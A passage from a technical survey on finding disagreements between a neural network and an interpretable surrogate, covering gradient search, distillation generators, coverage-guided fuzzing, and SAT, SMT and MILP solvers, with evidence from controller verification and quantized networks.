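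*Contract And Conquer* (2026) instead trains a differentiable model on the black box's outputs, then runs a projected gradient search on that model. A disagreement found this way still needs to be checked against the real network.

Particle swarm search, which Hu and colleagues also use, needs no gradient. It moves a group of inputs through the domain, pulling each one towards the best point it has visited and the best point any member of the group has visited. Because the method only compares values of the objective, it can work with an unsmoothed tree or forest despite the jumps in its output.

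### Where the search stalls

Flat gradients often come from the objective. Suppose a two-class network scores "approve" 10 points above "reject". The softmax probability of approval is then 0.99995, and changing the margin by a tenth of a point changes the probability by only about 0.000005. An oracle that follows the probability barely moves, while one that follows the raw margin avoids this problem. Clipped objectives that are positive for disagreements and zero everywhere else are worse, because they give no direction from most starting points. Hu and colleagues added the swarm partly because of such objectives, and partly because the hidden units in their networks saturate, so their output hardly changes for large inputs.

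Training can also flatten a network. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) tested networks trained with defensive distillation, a method that reduces gradients near the training points. Distillation protected the networks against a one-step attack that used their own gradients, but the same attack succeeded when it used the gradients of a substitute network trained on their outputs. The first attack had missed vulnerable inputs that existed, so a gradient search that finds no counterexamples on a flattened network is poor evidence that the surrogate agrees with it.

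Even with a good gradient, a search may end in a local minimum, where every small change raises the margin although the margin is negative elsewhere in the box. Restarts help if enough starting points lead to a disagreement. If 2 per cent of them do, 100 random starts succeed with probability 87 per cent, and 149 are needed for 95 per cent. Gradient search can have an advantage over random sampling because the starting points that lead to disagreements may cover far more of the box than the disagreements themselves. Mukherjee and colleagues save time by abandoning an image if the network's confidence in the chosen class is still below 0.3 after 300 steps.

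A search can also stop at a boundary that both models share. Suppose the network, like the tree, rejects applicants with a ratio above 20 per cent. A search over the whole domain that only tries to change the network's label will cross this boundary, where the tree's label also changes. Confining the search to the leaf prevents the crossing, but the ratio may still dominate the gradient. If the gradient for the ratio is 50 times the gradient for the loan amount, a step of fixed length moves the loan amount by about a fiftieth of that length, while the projection cancels the change in the ratio. The search then stays near the edge of the box and hardly explores larger loans. Sign steps avoid this, as does removing blocked features from the gradient before rescaling it.

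### Evidence from learned controllers

Some of the most detailed evidence on PGD in refinement loops comes from control engineering. There, the loop refines a neural network that controls a physical system and a certificate that the system is stable, rather than a surrogate. The certificate is a Lyapunov function, which gives every state of the system a number, zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If the number falls along every path from a region, the system settles at the target. A counterexample is a state where the number does not fall, or from which the system leaves the region. The learner adds each counterexample to the training data and adjusts both the controller and the Lyapunov function.

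In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) used PGD during training, where earlier methods had called a solver, and ran a complete verifier, α,β-CROWN, only after training. Verification took 33 seconds for a pendulum, 39 seconds for a path-following vehicle and 1.1 hours for a 2D quadrotor. When the controller received only sensor readings instead of the full state, verification took 94 seconds for the pendulum and 8.9 hours for the quadrotor. At 8.9 hours a round, 50 rounds would take more than 18 days, although a solver can finish sooner in rounds where it finds a counterexample.

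The certified regions for the pendulum and the vehicle strictly contained those of all the earlier methods in the comparison, but PGD was only one of the changes. Earlier methods required the Lyapunov function to fall throughout a fixed box, including states from which the controller could not be shown to bring the system back. For the quadrotor, PGD always found counterexamples under that requirement. Yang and colleagues imposed the condition only inside the region they wanted to certify, and PGD soon stopped finding counterexamples during training. Their results show that counterexamples from PGD can be enough to train a controller that passes a complete check, but not how the same training would have gone with a solver as the oracle.

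PGD is less useful if the first model is poor. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, found that counterexamples then accumulate faster than training can remove them. Their method first trains a controller that nearly works, using states from both inside and outside the estimated stable region, and only then refines it with PGD counterexamples. They removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, testing it on a cartpole (a cart balancing a pole) and a two-dimensional quadrotor:

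| Training | Complete verification | Strong PGD search finds no violation | Sampled paths all reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample refinement only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First stage only | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Both stages, with random sampling of states | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both stages, cartpole | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both stages, quadrotor | No result | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are success rates, and the first three rows are the same for both systems. After the first stage alone, every sampled path reached the target, but PGD found violations. This isn't a direct comparison of sampling with PGD, because a system can reach its target even if the Lyapunov function rises on the way. For a surrogate, the practical lesson is to fit it to plenty of labelled inputs before starting the oracle.

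Li and colleagues also found that, on a pendulum with a strong motor, the regions certified by Yang and colleagues' method had an average volume of 70.6, against 2,946.5 for Li and colleagues' method. Both methods use PGD to find counterexamples, so the oracle doesn't account for the difference. Li and colleagues attribute it to the choice of training region and training states. On a quadrotor with 12 state variables, longer PGD runs with more restarts often still found counterexamples after Li and colleagues' refinement, although more than a million sampled paths all reached the target.

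Hu and colleagues combine three searches: PGD, the particle swarm and a generative network that turns random noise into candidate counterexamples. They train the generator to maximise the violation of the stability conditions. When the searches find nothing more, the SMT solver dReal checks the domain outside a small ball around the target, and they add any violation it finds to the training data. For a chaotic system with three variables, they used PGD alone. For a magnet that levitates an iron ball, they added a swarm of 1,000 particles, which moved for 60 steps. The solver confirmed the conditions in both cases. They tried only one set of searches on each example, so the results don't show how much the swarm contributed. Neither example used the generator.

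Better search can't fix every failure. *PolarNet* (Zhong, Ye et al., 2026) describes Lyapunov networks that develop extra minima, where the system can get stuck away from the target. The usual training penalty is zero at these points even though the stability condition fails there. Adding counterexamples reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, so *PolarNet* changes the network's architecture to allow only one minimum. Similarly, better counterexamples can't help a shallow tree reproduce a diagonal boundary that it cannot represent.

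### Generators trained to find disagreements

PGD runs a new search for each counterexample. A generator can instead learn to produce many inputs on which the surrogate and the network disagree. This idea comes from knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher". The student corresponds to the surrogate, though it is no easier to interpret than the teacher.

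Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, trained a student without real data. Their generator turns random noise into images and learns to maximise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's. The student then learns to reduce the divergence on those images. The student gets ten updates for each generator update, which gives it time to correct the current disagreements and pushes the generator to produce different images.

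The student classified 94.06 per cent of real test images correctly on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, compared with 95.88 per cent for a student distilled on all 73,000 training images. On CIFAR-10, a set of everyday objects and animals in ten classes, it reached 83.69 per cent, compared with 94.73 per cent for the teacher and 91.04 per cent for the same student architecture trained directly on the real images. These figures measure accuracy, not fidelity. Micaelli and Storkey also compared the models near decision boundaries, by moving test images step by step towards other classes and recording both models' outputs. The student matched its teacher significantly better in these comparisons than a student distilled on real data did.

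The method needs the teacher's gradients. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, removed this requirement by estimating how the disagreement changes with each image, then using ordinary backpropagation to adjust the generator. Their student reached 0.99 times the teacher's accuracy on SVHN with 2 million queries, and 0.92 times on CIFAR-10 with 20 million. On SVHN, the simpler task, a student trained on random inputs already passed 84 per cent accuracy, so the generator had less room to improve accuracy.

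Truong and colleagues also found that KL divergence gives the generator less signal as the two models converge, because its gradient shrinks with the gap between their scores. The signal is therefore weakest when disagreements are hardest to find. Using the sum of absolute differences between the raw scores avoids this problem and produced more accurate students. *Conditional Pseudo-Supervised Contrast for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2025) keeps KL divergence but adds a second measure of distance, because KL differences can be hard to detect when there are many classes. Its generator also takes a class as input, so the user can request examples of a particular class. For networks that return only labels, *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) describes a method that changes the generator's objective and no longer estimates the network's gradient.

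All these students are differentiable. A generator for a decision tree would need a smoothed copy of the tree or a separate objective for each leaf, and the bank would have to train another neural network to test a tree with only eight leaves. PGD is simpler for a model of that size.

### Typical finds

Gradient search tends to return inputs near decision boundaries. A search that stops at the first disagreement has only just crossed the network's boundary, so the margin is barely negative. Continuing towards a larger violation takes more steps, and the repair experiments by Boetius and colleagues, which include a gradient falsifier, are relevant to whether those steps are worthwhile. When Micaelli and Storkey let points move freely in a small two-dimensional example, the points typically moved along the decision boundaries, where student and teacher were most likely to differ. Once the boundaries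 matched, some points left them and reached isolated regions of disagreement.

Gradient-based search also tends to find counterexamples unlike real data, because the margin doesn't measure realism. After about a tenth of Micaelli and Storkey's training run, most generated images were fine-grained patterns that meant little to people. The teacher's average probability for its top class was still about 0.8 during training, so a confidence threshold would not have removed them all. Text generators behave similarly. In *Towards Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Processing* (2020), the generated sentences were nonsense but varied enough to train a student to 65.1 per cent accuracy. A simpler version of the generator repeated common words, and its student reached 56.3 per cent.

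Unrealistic inputs can therefore provide useful information about a network. The validity constraints of Simonetto and colleagues exclude some of these inputs when they are unwanted. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) adds a gradient that steers its search towards regions where real records are common, and corrects its surrogate only in the regions the search visits.

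*Teacher Guided Training* (2022) warns that a generator trained against the student can drift away from the real data. It keeps a pretrained generator fixed and searches over the generator's internal representation of an example rather than the example itself. For credit records, small changes to that representation could alter the loan amount and the monthly instalment together. The search can return only examples the generator can produce, a limit it shares with random draws from a generator.

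## Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing tests software by running a program on many randomly altered inputs and looking for failures. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the program each input exercises, and it keeps any input that exercises a new part as a starting point for further changes. An oracle for the refinement loop can work the same way, looking for disagreements between the two models instead of crashes. It needs no gradient, and unlike random sampling it builds on earlier inputs, even those on which they agreed.

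Ordinary fuzzers record which lines of code and branches a program executes for each input. Odena and Goodfellow explain in *TensorFuzz* (2018) that this doesn't work for a neural network, because the network performs the same matrix multiplications whatever the input. The same lines often run for two inputs that produce very different outputs. A fuzzer for networks therefore tracks activations, the numerical outputs of the hidden units.

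### The algorithm

1. Fill a pool with seeds, which are inputs on which surrogate and network agree, such as past applications.
2. Choose an input from the pool and change it at random. Discard the mutant if it lies outside the search domain.
3. Run the network and the surrogate on the mutant. If their outputs differ, return it as a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, compare the network's activations with the record of earlier ones. If they are new, add the mutant to the pool and update the record.
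5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

Step 4 lets the search reach inputs that a single mutation can't. Suppose a past applicant with an income of $52,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of 19 per cent wanted $12,000 over five years, and each mutation changes the loan by at most $15,000. The faulty $38,000 application is then out of reach of any single mutation. But if one hidden unit switches on only when the loan exceeds 40 per cent of income, a mutant with a $24,000 loan is the first to activate it. The fuzzer keeps this mutant for that reason, even though both models still approve it, and a later change of $14,000 produces the counterexample.

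Fuzzers differ in how they choose inputs from the pool. Odena and Goodfellow favour recent additions, since these are more likely to lead to new behaviour. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a fuzzer that gives each input a weight, with one amount for new coverage and another for violating the property under test, and chooses inputs in proportion to their weights. In a refinement loop, the amount for violations would lead the oracle to search again near earlier counterexamples. Each mutant requires one run of each model and a comparison with the record, and the fuzzer can process mutants in large batches.

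### Coverage measures

The definition of "new" in step 4 determines which mutants survive:

| Measure | A mutant is new if |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | it switches on a hidden unit that no earlier input switched on |
| *k*-multisection coverage | it reaches a new section of some unit's range, after dividing the range seen in training into *k* sections |
| Boundary coverage | it takes some unit above or below its training range for the first time |
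| Activation distance | its activations lie further than a distance *L* from all those on record |

Neuron coverage, which dates from 2017, is the share of a network's units that the tests switch on. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes it as the counterpart of statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. It soon stops guiding the fuzzer, because few units are left to switch on. Odena and Goodfellow cite a digit classifier for which 25 random test images gave close to full coverage. In a credit network with 30 hidden units, at most 30 mutants can enter the pool, because each has to switch on a new unit. Dividing each unit's range into 100 sections raises the limit to 3,000, because a mutant then only has to reach a new section.

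The first three measures also treat every unit separately. Suppose one unit responds to large loans and another to five-year terms. Once the pool contains a large three-year loan and a small five-year loan, neuron coverage does not count a large five-year loan as new, even though no earlier input activated both units together. Odena and Goodfellow introduced activation distance, which can detect such combinations, and often got good results by tracking only the output scores or the layer before them. The user has to tune *L*, because every mutant counts as new if it is very small and none does if it is very large.

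Some measures are defined on pairs of units, and these take a lot of computation. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) compares how much computation the various measures require. For one pairwise measure, the number of operations grows with the square of both the number of test inputs and the number of units, reaching about 10^14 for 10,000 inputs and 1,000 units.

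*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) compared six measures on seven image networks, fuzzing for 24 hours with each, and counted how many of the generated images exposed differences between the network and a copy with 16-bit instead of 32-bit weights. Neuron coverage gave the lowest count for all seven networks. On one of them, ResNet-20, it stopped adding images to the pool after 24 batches and exposed no differences. Each of four measures came first on at least one network. The experiment compared the measures only with each other, so it doesn't show how many differences unguided mutation would have exposed.

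### Tests on compressed networks

Most of the evidence on fuzzing for disagreements comes from quantization, which stores a network's weights with fewer bits so that the network fits on small devices such as phones. The compressed copy serves as the surrogate. It is no more readable than the original, but it usually matches the original much more closely than an eight-leaf tree would.

In an early test of this kind, Odena and Goodfellow trained a 32-bit network on the MNIST handwritten digits, then reduced its weights and activations to 16 bits. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. The fuzzer then added random noise to test images, tracking only the 32-bit version's activations. For about 70 per cent of the images tried, it found a nearby image on which the two versions disagreed. Random search with the same number of mutations found none.

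The perfect test score and the 70 per cent are compatible. By the formula for a clean sampling test, 10,000 draws without a disagreement put the disagreement rate below 0.03 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The 70 per cent is the share of seeds with at least one disagreement nearby, which can be high even if disagreements are extremely rare. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) instead gives upper bounds on the disagreement rate, of about 2 per cent for 4-bit copies of the language models DistilBERT and GPT-2.

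The noise could change each pixel by at most 0.4. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a full-strength pixel in the digit stays at 0.6 or above and an empty background pixel at 0.4 or below, so the digit remains legible. Odena and Goodfellow wanted mutants with a clear class because a disagreement on a meaningless image is less interesting. But the permitted images can look like heavy static, unlike natural variation in handwriting. For credit applications with incomes from $50,000 to $150,000, the same limit would allow a change of $40,000, enough to describe a different applicant. An oracle for a surrogate can allow such a change because the network labels the mutant, which only has to be a plausible application.

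TensorFuzz did less well in a later comparison in *DiffChaser* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019). With two minutes per seed image, it found disagreements between networks and their 16-bit copies for none of the seeds on one digit network, 2 per cent on another, and 40 per cent on ResNet-20, which classifies small colour photographs. A gradient-based tool succeeded on 1, 4 and 21 per cent, and DiffChaser succeeded on every seed. DiffChaser evolves a population of 1,000 mutated inputs towards points where the network's two highest class scores are nearly equal, because two similar models usually disagree close to a boundary. A small tree can also be wrong far from the network's boundaries, where DiffChaser doesn't search.

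DiffChaser also found disagreements when Apple's CoreML only changed the file format of the three networks, without quantizing them. The search succeeded for 85 to 100 per cent of seeds, so a high success rate doesn't mean that a copy is poor.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, needed far fewer attempts. Their tool, DFLARE, mutates one image at a time and keeps the mutant if it scores at least as high as the best so far. While the labels agree, the score is

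1000 × |*p*_f(*x*) − *p*_g(*x*)| + *N*(*x*),

where *p*_f and *p*_g are the two models' probabilities for their top class, and *N* is 1 if the pair of output vectors is unlike any seen before and 0 otherwise. Novelty thus decides only between mutants whose probability gaps are within 0.001 of each other. On 21 pairs of networks DFLARE succeeded for every seed, after 25 queries on average, where a query runs both models once. DiffChaser averaged 3,643.

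Removing the novelty term from DFLARE lowered the average success rate to 83 per cent and multiplied the number of queries by 55. On an 8-bit copy of a digit network, the success rate fell to 41 per cent. This is strong evidence that keeping novel inputs helps to find disagreements. DFLARE needs only the models' output probabilities, so the bank that rents its scoring model could use it if the web interface returns them.

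Of the 21 pairs, the three that paired a teacher with a distilled student are the closest to a network and its surrogate. DFLARE needed only four to six queries to find a disagreement in these pairs. Random sampling would need about seven on average for a tree that disagrees with its network on one input in seven, so fuzzing adds little until the surrogate is fairly accurate.

### More realistic mutations

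Random noise is a crude way to alter an image. DeepHunter uses eight transformations, including brightness changes, blurring and rotation. It allows at most one shift, rescaling, shear or rotation in total in a chain of mutations, because combining several is more likely to make the image meaningless.

Ben Braiek and Khomh (2019), in *DeepEvolution*, searched for the settings of such transformations instead of changing pixels directly. They tried seven search algorithms, all guided by neuron coverage. Starting from 100 images, the algorithms found 66 to 136 disagreements between a network and its 16-bit copy, while TensorFuzz found 17 with the same number of tests. However, TensorFuzz only added noise, so the improvement may come from the transformations rather than the search.

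Transforming test inputs can expose many more disagreements, even without a search. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, compared a digit-recognition network with an 8-bit copy. The two disagreed on 14 of 10,000 test images and on 542 of the foggy versions of those images.

*DiverGet* (Haj Yahmed, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2022) restricts the search to distortions that occur naturally in hyperspectral images, which record hundreds of wavelengths. Its success rate was on average four times DiffChaser's. The paper argues that disagreements on unnatural inputs are weak evidence about the effects of quantization, because the original network would often be wrong on those inputs too. This argument is weaker for a surrogate, which has to reproduce the network's mistakes.

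### Correcting the disagreements

Finding disagreements was easier than removing them. Tian and colleagues trained a small additional network to recover the original model's label from the compressed model's output. On images held back from training, it corrected 33 per cent of the disagreements and created new ones on 4 per cent of the images where the models had agreed. When they ran DFLARE on six of the repaired models, it still found a disagreement from every seed, but it needed 1.5 to 4.5 times as many queries.

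Hu and colleagues (2022) added disagreements from the test data to the original training data, trained the original network further and quantized it again. For a network that identifies animals in camera-trap photographs, this removed 445 of 469 disagreements but introduced 438 new ones. The total fell for seven of the eight networks, in one case from 540 to 401, although they conclude that retraining doesn't reduce it.

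A refinement loop has an advantage here, because the network stays fixed and only the surrogate changes. If the learner splits one leaf of a tree, the other leaves keep their labels, so the correction can't create disagreements there. Relearning the whole tree after each counterexample loses this guarantee.

### The dispute over coverage

Coverage is a doubtful measure of how well a set of inputs tests a network. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its main finding in its title. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, agree with an earlier study that coverage-driven methods are less effective than gradient-based ones. But retraining on the inputs found by gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that coverage-driven methods had uncovered. The two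 approaches apparently find different faults, so coverage-driven methods may still be worth running.

Another objection is that coverage favours unnatural inputs. Boundary coverage does so by definition, because a mutant counts as new only if it takes a unit's output outside the range seen in training. In the DeepHunter experiments, ordinary test images covered 0.4 per cent of these boundary regions on average, and fuzzing raised this to 10.8 per cent. Realistic mutations and a restricted search domain reduce the problem but don't remove it.

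Critics and supporters of coverage are partly judging different uses of it. A fuzzer uses coverage to decide which mutants to keep, and a coverage measure can help with this even if the final score is weak evidence about the network. TensorFuzz's advantage over random search and the DFLARE experiment without the novelty term both support this use, but they don't support treating high coverage as evidence that the surrogate and network agree. A fuzzer that finds no disagreement also gives no PAC bound, because its mutants are not independent draws from a stated distribution.

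Researchers are still working on better coverage measures. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists proposals up to 2024, including measures for whole layers and for units that are critical to a particular class. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) re-examines a layer-wise measure from 2023 with new experiments, and *FuzzInsight* (2026) studies the trade-off between a fuzzer's efficiency and its effectiveness. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* still relies on neuron coverage.

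### Suitable cases

Fuzzing is most useful where gradient search can't work well. Networks with integer weights have no usable gradient, and software for running compressed models often returns only outputs. Gradients can also lead to the wrong inputs, because an attack on one model doesn't select for inputs that a similar model classifies differently. Tian and colleagues used two gradient attacks to make images that fool a digit network, and tested them on three compressed models. On average, only 18.6 in 10,000 images caused a disagreement.

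Coverage-guided fuzzing also suits structured inputs, because the user can write mutations that keep them valid. For a credit application, a mutation can change the loan amount and recalculate the monthly instalment. For text, Odena and Goodfellow deleted, added or replaced single characters. In 24 hours, their fuzzer got a small language model to produce six of ten forbidden words, while random search got it to produce one. For recurrent networks, the states of a learned automaton can also guide the search.

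The seeds matter as much as the mutations. When Ben Braiek and Khomh doubled the number of seed images from 50 to 100, most of their search algorithms found about twice as many disagreements. Good seeds are especially useful for rare groups, which random sampling seldom reaches. For example, a bank that has 20 applications from such a group can start fuzzing from all of them.

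## SAT, SMT and MILP solvers

A solver searches for a counterexample using the network's weights. The user writes the network, the surrogate and the search domain as constraints, adds the condition that the two outputs differ, and runs the solver to find an input that satisfies all of them. If no such input exists, a complete solver can prove it. Random sampling, gradient search and fuzzing can't, because they run the network on one input at a time and leave most of the domain untested.

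The choice of solver depends on the kind of constraint. A SAT solver handles constraints on variables that are either true or false. A mixed integer linear programming (MILP) solver handles linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver handles logical combinations of statements that can be about arithmetic, such as "either *a* ≥ 0 or *y* = 0".

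### Writing a leaf as constraints

Most of a ReLU network is linear already. Each unit computes a weighted sum *a* of its inputs, the pre-activation, and only then outputs *y* = max(0, *a*). To encode this last step, the user needs a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* for *a* over the search domain. If *l* is negative and *u* positive, five constraints describe the unit exactly:

- *y* ≥ 0
- *y* ≥ *a*
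- *y* ≤ *a* − *l*(1 − *z*)
- *y* ≤ *uz*
- *z* is 0 or 1

When *z* = 1, the second and third constraints force *y* = *a*, so the unit is on. When *z* = 0, the first and fourth force *y* = 0, so it is off. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general form of this encoding that also covers leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero.

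For example, a hidden unit in the credit network might switch on when the loan exceeds 40 per cent of income. In thousands of dollars, *a* = loan − 0.4 × income. In the "approve" leaf, loans run from 0 to 40 and incomes from 50 to 150, so *l* = 0 − 60 = −60 and *u* = 40 − 20 = 20. For the application with a loan of $38,000 and an income of $52,000, *a* = 17.2, so the output must be at least 17.2, which is possible only if *z* = 1. For a loan of $12,000 at the same income, *a* = −8.8, and *z* must be 0 because *z* = 1 would require an output that is both negative and at least zero.

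The leaf adds a lower and an upper limit for each feature. MILP solvers accept only non-strict inequalities, so "income above $50,000" becomes "income at least $50,000.01" if incomes are in whole cents. Dai and colleagues also had to work around this restriction. A loan term of 36 or 60 months becomes 36 + 24*t*, where *t* is 0 or 1. For a fixed term and interest rate, the monthly instalment is proportional to the loan amount, which is a linear constraint. If the rate can vary too, the relation is not linear, and the user has to approximate it or run a separate search for each rate.

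Finally, the user asks for a different label, so the network's score for "reject" must exceed its score for "approve". With more than two classes, the solver can run once for each class other than the leaf's.

Narrow leaves make the problem easier. In a leaf for incomes above $100,000, the example unit's pre-activation is at most 40 − 40 = 0, so the unit is always off and needs no *z*. Only unstable units, which can be either on or off in the box, add to the difficulty. Interval arithmetic combines the extreme values of the inputs to give quick but loose limits for *a*. Dai and colleagues list linear programming and MILP as alternatives, which take longer but can give tighter limits.

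The same scheme can encode a random forest without listing all its regions. Each leaf of each tree gets a variable that is 1 if the input reaches that leaf, and the variables for one tree must add up to 1. A forest of eight trees with eight leaves each needs 64 such variables, although there are nearly 17 million ways to pick one leaf from each tree.

### Splitting into cases

Thirty unstable units have 2^30, or about a billion, possible on/off patterns. Solvers rule out many patterns at a time instead of checking each one.

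An SMT solver sets one unit to on or off, checks whether any input satisfies all the choices so far, and backtracks when it meets a contradiction, recording the cause. Suppose a second unit switches on when the loan exceeds 30 per cent of income. Since income is positive, no application can have the 40 per cent unit on and the 30 per cent unit off. Once the solver finds this conflict, it never tries that combination again, which eliminates a quarter of all patterns. The verifier NeuralSAT combines such conflict learning, a technique from SAT solving, with bounds on the network's outputs.

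Branch and bound starts from a simplified network. If *z* may take any value between 0 and 1, the ReLU constraints only require *y* to lie between max(0, *a*) and a straight line:

*y* ≤ *u*(*a* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*).

For the example unit, the line is 0.25*a* + 15. At *a* = −8.8 the relaxed unit may output anything from 0 to 12.8, although the real unit outputs 0. The relaxed network includes every behaviour of the real one, so if its margin stays positive throughout a box, the real margin does too. The search for one leaf runs as follows:

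1. Compute a lower bound on the margin in the leaf's box, using the relaxed units.
2. If the bound is positive, the network gives the leaf's label everywhere in this part of the domain. Discard the part.
3. Otherwise, take the input at which the relaxed margin is lowest and run the real network on it. If the label differs from the leaf's, return the input as a counterexample.
4. If the label is the same, the candidate was spurious. Choose an unstable unit and split the problem in two, one part with the unit on and one with it off. That unit is now exactly linear in both parts.
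5. Repeat for the remaining parts. When none are left, the leaf has no disagreements.

In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) find the candidate in step 3 with almost no computation. Their lower bound is a linear function of the input, so its minimum over a box lies at a corner. Each feature takes its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and its upper limit if it is negative.

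The choice of unit in step 4 strongly affects the number of parts. Li and colleagues compare a unit whose pre-activation runs from −2 to 18 with one that runs from −4 to 4. If the spurious candidate puts the first unit at 8 and the second at 0, the relaxation overstates their outputs by up to 1 and 2 respectively. Splitting the second unit removes twice as large an error at that point, although a simple rule would split the first because its range is wider. Li and colleagues' verifier chooses units by such errors, and it produced smaller search trees and ran faster than established methods on image networks. Davis (2026) tests the effect of candidate splits before committing to one, which consistently sped up both the SMT-based verifier Marabou and the branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN.

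### Any disagreement or the largest

A solver can search a leaf for any input with a negative margin (a feasibility query) or for the input with the lowest margin, the most-violating counterexample (an optimisation query). The encoding is the same, but the solver can answer a feasibility query as soon as it finds one disagreement, while for an optimisation query it must also prove that no other input has a lower margin. The feasibility query is easier even on a leaf without disagreements. If the true minimum margin is 3, for example, it is enough to prove a lower bound of 0.01. Whether the largest disagreement is worth the extra time depends on how the learner uses it.

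Dai and colleagues used a MILP solver to find counterexamples while training neural controllers for a pendulum and for quadrotors in two and three dimensions. As in the control experiments with gradient search, a counterexample is a state that violates the Lyapunov condition used to prove stability. The solver finds the state with the largest violation. If the maximum violation is zero, the condition holds throughout the region.

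One solver run can also return many counterexamples. The solver works through a tree of subproblems to find the worst state, and any of them may yield another violation. Dai and colleagues add these states to the training data together with the worst one. An oracle for a surrogate can do the same, so that one long run supplies many corrections. However, when the solver searches one leaf at a time, all the counterexamples from a run lie in that leaf, and several may reveal the same fault in the surrogate.

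### Counterexample, proof or timeout

A solver run can end with a counterexample, a proof that none exists, or a timeout. A proof involves no distribution or error probability, unlike a sampling test that finds no counterexample. A proof for a leaf also remains valid if the learner later splits that leaf into smaller leaves with the same label.

A loop that treats a timeout as agreement loses its guarantee, but a query that times out can still give a useful bound. Suppose an optimisation query on a two-class network stops with a lower bound of −0.4 on the margin and no counterexample. In any remaining disagreement, the network then favours the other class by at most 0.4, which corresponds to a softmax confidence of at most about 60 per cent. The oracle can also split the leaf's box in half and query each half separately, since smaller boxes have fewer unstable units.

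### SAT encodings of binarized networks

In a binarized neural network, each weight is +1 or −1 and each hidden unit has only two possible outputs. These networks need little memory and suit small devices. They also suit SAT solvers, because a unit amounts to a count. Suppose a unit takes three yes/no inputs, with weight +1 for a permanent job, −1 for an earlier default and +1 for home ownership, and a bias of −1. It switches on when

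job − default + home − 1 ≥ 0.

Replacing "default" with "no default" turns this into the condition that at least two of three statements are true: permanent job, no default, home owner. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018) showed how to translate a whole binarized network into such conditions and then into a Boolean formula, without approximation. For a network with five fully connected layers, they could find a small change that altered the predicted class, or prove that there was none, for up to 95 per cent of digit images.

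A tree on yes/no inputs is even simpler to encode, because each leaf fixes a few of the variables. The disagreement query combines the network's formula, the fixed variables and the condition that the network's label differs from the leaf's. For a continuous feature such as income, the user must choose thresholds or a binary representation before training the network.

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) note that a network with only a few hundred units can produce a formula with millions of variables and clauses. Their solver instead keeps each unit as a single counting condition. For example, if a unit is on only when at least two of three statements are true, and one is already false, the solver can set the other two to true as soon as it decides that the unit is on. They measured a ninefold speed-up over earlier methods that also produce a checkable proof. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying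 Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses an SMT solver, which can also handle networks that mix binarized and ordinary units.

### Compiling a network into a decision diagram

A 2019 method runs the full refinement loop on a binarized network with a SAT solver as the oracle. According to Tao, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Synthesizing Binarized Neural Networks*, an Angluin-style learner compiles the network's behaviour on a given region into an ordered binary decision diagram. This resembles a decision tree in which each node tests one yes/no input, but identical subtrees are stored only once and every path tests the inputs in the same order.

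In each round, the SAT solver searches the region for an input on which the learner's current diagram and the network differ. If none exists, the diagram matches the network exactly on that region. Angluin's assumption holds here, unlike for small trees, because a large enough diagram can represent any function of yes/no inputs.

*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues) reports that its method took 403 seconds on a very small network, with 64 inputs, five hidden units and two outputs. The region contained all inputs that differ from a given image in at most six pixels, or about 83 million inputs. At a million forward passes a second, running the network on every input in the region would take 83 seconds, so enumeration would be faster at this size. However, the decision diagram that the method builds can then answer further questions, such as how many inputs in the region get a particular label.

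Zhang and colleagues build the diagram directly from the network's counting conditions, without a learner or an oracle. For a larger network with 64 inputs and ten hidden units, this took about three seconds on a region of the same size and gave a diagram of 592,000 nodes. They tested a network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units on regions around ten images:

| Pixels that may change | Inputs in the region | Mean time | Mean number of nodes |
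|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 | 0.65 s | 5,295 |
| 3 | 166,751 | 23 s | 106,754 |
| 4 | 4.1 million | 11 min | 1.6 million |
| 5 | 79 million | 4.8 h (one of ten timed out) | 16 million |
| 6 | 1.3 billion | All ten ran out of memory | – |

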